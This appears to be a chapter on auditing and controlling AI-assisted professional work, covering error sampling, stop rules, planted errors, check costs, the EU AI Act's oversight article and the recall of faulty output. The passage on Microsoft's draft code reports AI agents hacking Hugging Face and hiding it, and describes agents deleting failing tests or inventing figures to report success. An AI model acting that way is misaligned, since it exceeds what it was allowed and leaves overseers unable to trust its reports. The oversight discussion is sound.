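If 2% of documents contain an error, a reviewer who recognises 80% of errors will notice one in only 1.6% of documents, and must check 186 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A small firm needs fewer checks. If an accounting practice files 300 returns a year and six are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every error has the same chance after checking 117 returns, which is more than a third of the total.

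Finding a few errors in a sample gives only a rough idea of how common they are. Three errors in 149 documents would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. The sample also has to be random, because staff and clients won't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

Audits can also track accuracy over time, though small samples can reveal a sharp drop in quality much sooner than a slight one. Suppose a firm checks 50 documents a month and normally finds errors in 2% of them, or one a month on average. It could adopt a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance for halting work, and pause the tool whenever four or more of the month's sampled documents contain errors. If the error rate stayed at 2%, this would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 50. If the rate jumped to 10%, the rule would have a 75% chance of catching the change in the first month. If it rose to 5%,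 the chance would be only 24% a month, and the firm would take about four months on average to catch it.

A firm can shorten that wait by keeping a fixed set of past cases with known answers and running the tool on them after every update. This is cheap and quick, but it tests only the tool, so it doesn't show whether staff have started asking harder questions or checking less.

### Planted errors

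Audits measure how many errors remain after review, and supervisors can plant errors to test how well reviewers catch them. Airports plant threats to test baggage screeners. Their X-ray machines can insert images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of real bags, record whether the screener notices, and then tell the screener it was a test. Without these tests, screeners might go for years without seeing a bomb, and supervisors couldn't tell an alert screener from an inattentive one.

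The same problem arises with a tool that is nearly always right. A firm could put 50 known errors into AI-written drafts over a year and count how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 30, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%.

The catch rate on planted errors also allows a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If the same reviewer found 12 real errors during the year, and those were 60% of the total, there were about 20 and she missed about eight. But the estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to catch as real ones. If she caught 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the firm would estimate 15 real errors when there were 30. Planting real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed would make the test more realistic.

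An error planted to test a reviewer can do harm if the reviewer misses it and nobody removes it. A false dose in a patient's notes, for example, could kill someone. The firm needs a list of every planted error and a system that blocks a document's release until someone has removed them. Reviewers should know that tests take place, though not when, because a secret test could look like a trap and give them a reason to hide mistakes.

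### When is a check worth its cost?

Few firms can check everything, so they need a rule for when to pause. The simple rule for whether the accountant should look up the treaty, *p* × *L* > *c*, assumes that a check always finds the error. If the check finds it only with probability *d*, it is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where, as before, *p* is the probability of an error, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the check. If there is a 2% chance of an error, an 80% chance of detecting it and a loss of $50,000, the check is worth up to 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800.

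That figure assumes that the reviewer never introduces errors. If the reviewer also changes 0.5% of right answers to equally costly wrong ones, the average harm is 0.98 × 0.005 × $50,000 = $245, and the check is worth only $555. Reuse makes a check worth more. If a firm's guidance on foreign rent will decide the tax of 40 clients who could each lose $50,000, checking it is worth up to 40 times the original figure, or $32,000. Firms should therefore check templates and guidance much more thoroughly than single documents.

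The error probability is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. A firm can work out the cost of a check from its time sheets, estimate the loss from past claims, and measure the detection rate with planted errors. To estimate the error probability, it needs correct answers for similar cases, which may arrive years later or never. The estimate also has to fit the particular case. A 2% average would mislead the accountant if the chatbot got 0.2% of local questions and 10% of cross-border ones wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, a check would be worth $80 on a local question and $4,000 on a cross-border one. Someone who doesn't know the field may not recognise which kind of question she has.

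She may not need an exact figure, though. If a check costs $300, then under the rule she should make it whenever the error probability is above $300 ÷ (0.8 × $50,000), or 0.75%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.75%, a firm would need about 400 random checks of similar cases with no errors. Few firms will have that many for an unusual question, so the check is usually worth making.

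### Who can stop the work?

A stop rule works only if someone has the authority to apply it. Junior staff often see a fault first, but they may hesitate to risk missing a deadline. The manager who can halt the work may have promised to finish it. One solution is to let anyone halt the tool and require a named senior person to approve its return. Some halts will be unnecessary, and if staff are penalized for those, they will stop halting the tool.

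The firm should also decide in advance what will trigger a recall, such as four errors in a monthly sample or a single invented source in a signed document. If that happens, staff should hold back any unsent work and list everything sent since the last good audit. More frequent audits make a recall earlier and smaller. If the tool produces 200 documents a month, quarterly audits could leave 600 documents in doubt, while monthly audits could leave 200.

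Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The safe state matters for AI agents, because halting one halfway through moving 400 client records could leave half of them in each place.

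Article 14 does not yet apply. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in section 2.

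Even then, Article 14 would do little for most of the professionals in this account. Annex III includes software that ranks job applicants and some tools that help judges research the law, but it probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot that an accountant asks about a treaty. The power to override an output also helps only people who suspect that the output is wrong, and the requirement on automation bias may be the weakest part of the article. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

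On 14 September 2026 Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft code of conduct for its MAI models. The draft says a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide a record of its actions from auditors. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes several clauses that bear on professional work. A model working by itself must have an agreed stopping condition, and it may not continue past that point or restart without new authorisation. It must also disclose operations with lasting effects before it runs them, which would presumably include deletions like the one reported in Kiro's case. If it cannot complete a task without meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

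The clause about failing in Microsoft's draft code of conduct responds to models that take dangerous steps to finish a job. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the need was urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). In an office, the same behaviour could lead an agent to delete a failing test or make up a missing figure so that it can report success. A firm would be better off with an unfinished job, if staff understand why the model stopped. Otherwise they may treat the refusal as a fault and give the task to a less careful tool.

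The draft code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and is not evidence that they do. Hennis reports that the company was not yet using it in training, and that a revised version would guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a customer would have to ask which model runs a particular feature. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of the vendor's position, not as a control. But some clauses are specific enough to test. For example, a firm could halt an agent midway through a practice task, then check whether it stopped, what it left unfinished and whether it tried to restart.

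A model that followed the code perfectly could still make unintentional errors. The accountant's chatbot gave the wrong article in a case where there was no rule to work around and no reason to stop.

### Recalling work that has already gone out

Stopping a tool prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in circulation. How to correct those depends on who controls the copies of the faulty work. Software firms can usually do this most easily, because they keep earlier versions and can roll back to the last one that worked. But a rollback doesn't reverse everything the faulty version did. If a billing program has sent 3,000 wrong invoices, restoring the earlier version prevents more of them, but someone still has to correct the ones already sent.

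The publisher of a document can correct or retract it, but has no control over copies that other people have made. KPMG could withdraw its report on AI agents, for example, but not the news stories that repeated its figures. A publisher can withdraw work quickly, as OpenAI did with three faulty mathematics manuscripts, but often nobody acts. Most of the biomedical papers with fabricated references were still uncorrected when researchers audited them.

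A retraction reaches only people who look at the original again. Everyone else needs a notice that identifies the error and the later work it could affect. For example, if tax guidance issued in March cited a treaty article that covers a different kind of income, the notice should say so and ask recipients to review any return that relied on it. A notice that says only "some figures have been updated" gives a busy reader no reason to reopen a finished file.

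To send a recall notice, a firm needs a record of where the output went. Suppose three people reuse a document and three more reuse each of theirs, making 12 later documents. If each person's records identify 70% of the people who reused their work, a notice passed from one to the next would reach, on average, about 2.1 of the first three documents and 4.4 of the other nine, just over half of the total. With records that are 90% complete, it would reach about ten of the 12. The share reached falls at each step because a person who never gets the notice can't pass it on.

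The record of AI-assisted work should identify the tool and its version, the date, the case, the person who checked the output, and every document or recipient the output went to. The version matters because one faulty update can affect hundreds of cases. Without that information, a tax firm might have to reopen all 1,200 of its returns with foreign income, which would take 600 hours at half an hour each. If its records showed that staff had used the faulty version for a treaty question on only 40 of those returns, the review would take 20 hours.

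The AI Act requires some records, but they won't always be enough to trace errors in AI-assisted work. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Tax inspectors may take years to find an error, and the logs may be gone by then. Logs of what a system did also don't show who later copied a paragraph of its output into an email. The Act uses "recall" to mean taking an AI system out of use, so recalling a faulty product would not by itself correct the advice it had already produced.

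Copying and pasting is the main weakness of any such record. Firms can reduce the problem by having staff link to a guidance page instead of copying its text, so that anyone who follows the link sees the corrected version. But a new mistake on the page can spread just as quickly, and correcting the page won't change a tax return already filed.

The person who finds an error may have reasons to keep quiet. Notifying clients can lead to complaints, refunds and claims, and others may be unlikely to notice the error. A firm can make silence less tempting by setting a rule in advance, such as notifying every affected client within ten days of confirming a material error. Having someone other than the work's author decide what counts as material also helps.

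If the accountant's firm found the mistake, it could quickly prepare an amended return for the client who inherited the flat. The trainee's client would be harder to reach, because the trainee took the answer from the firm's guidance and may not have recorded doing so.
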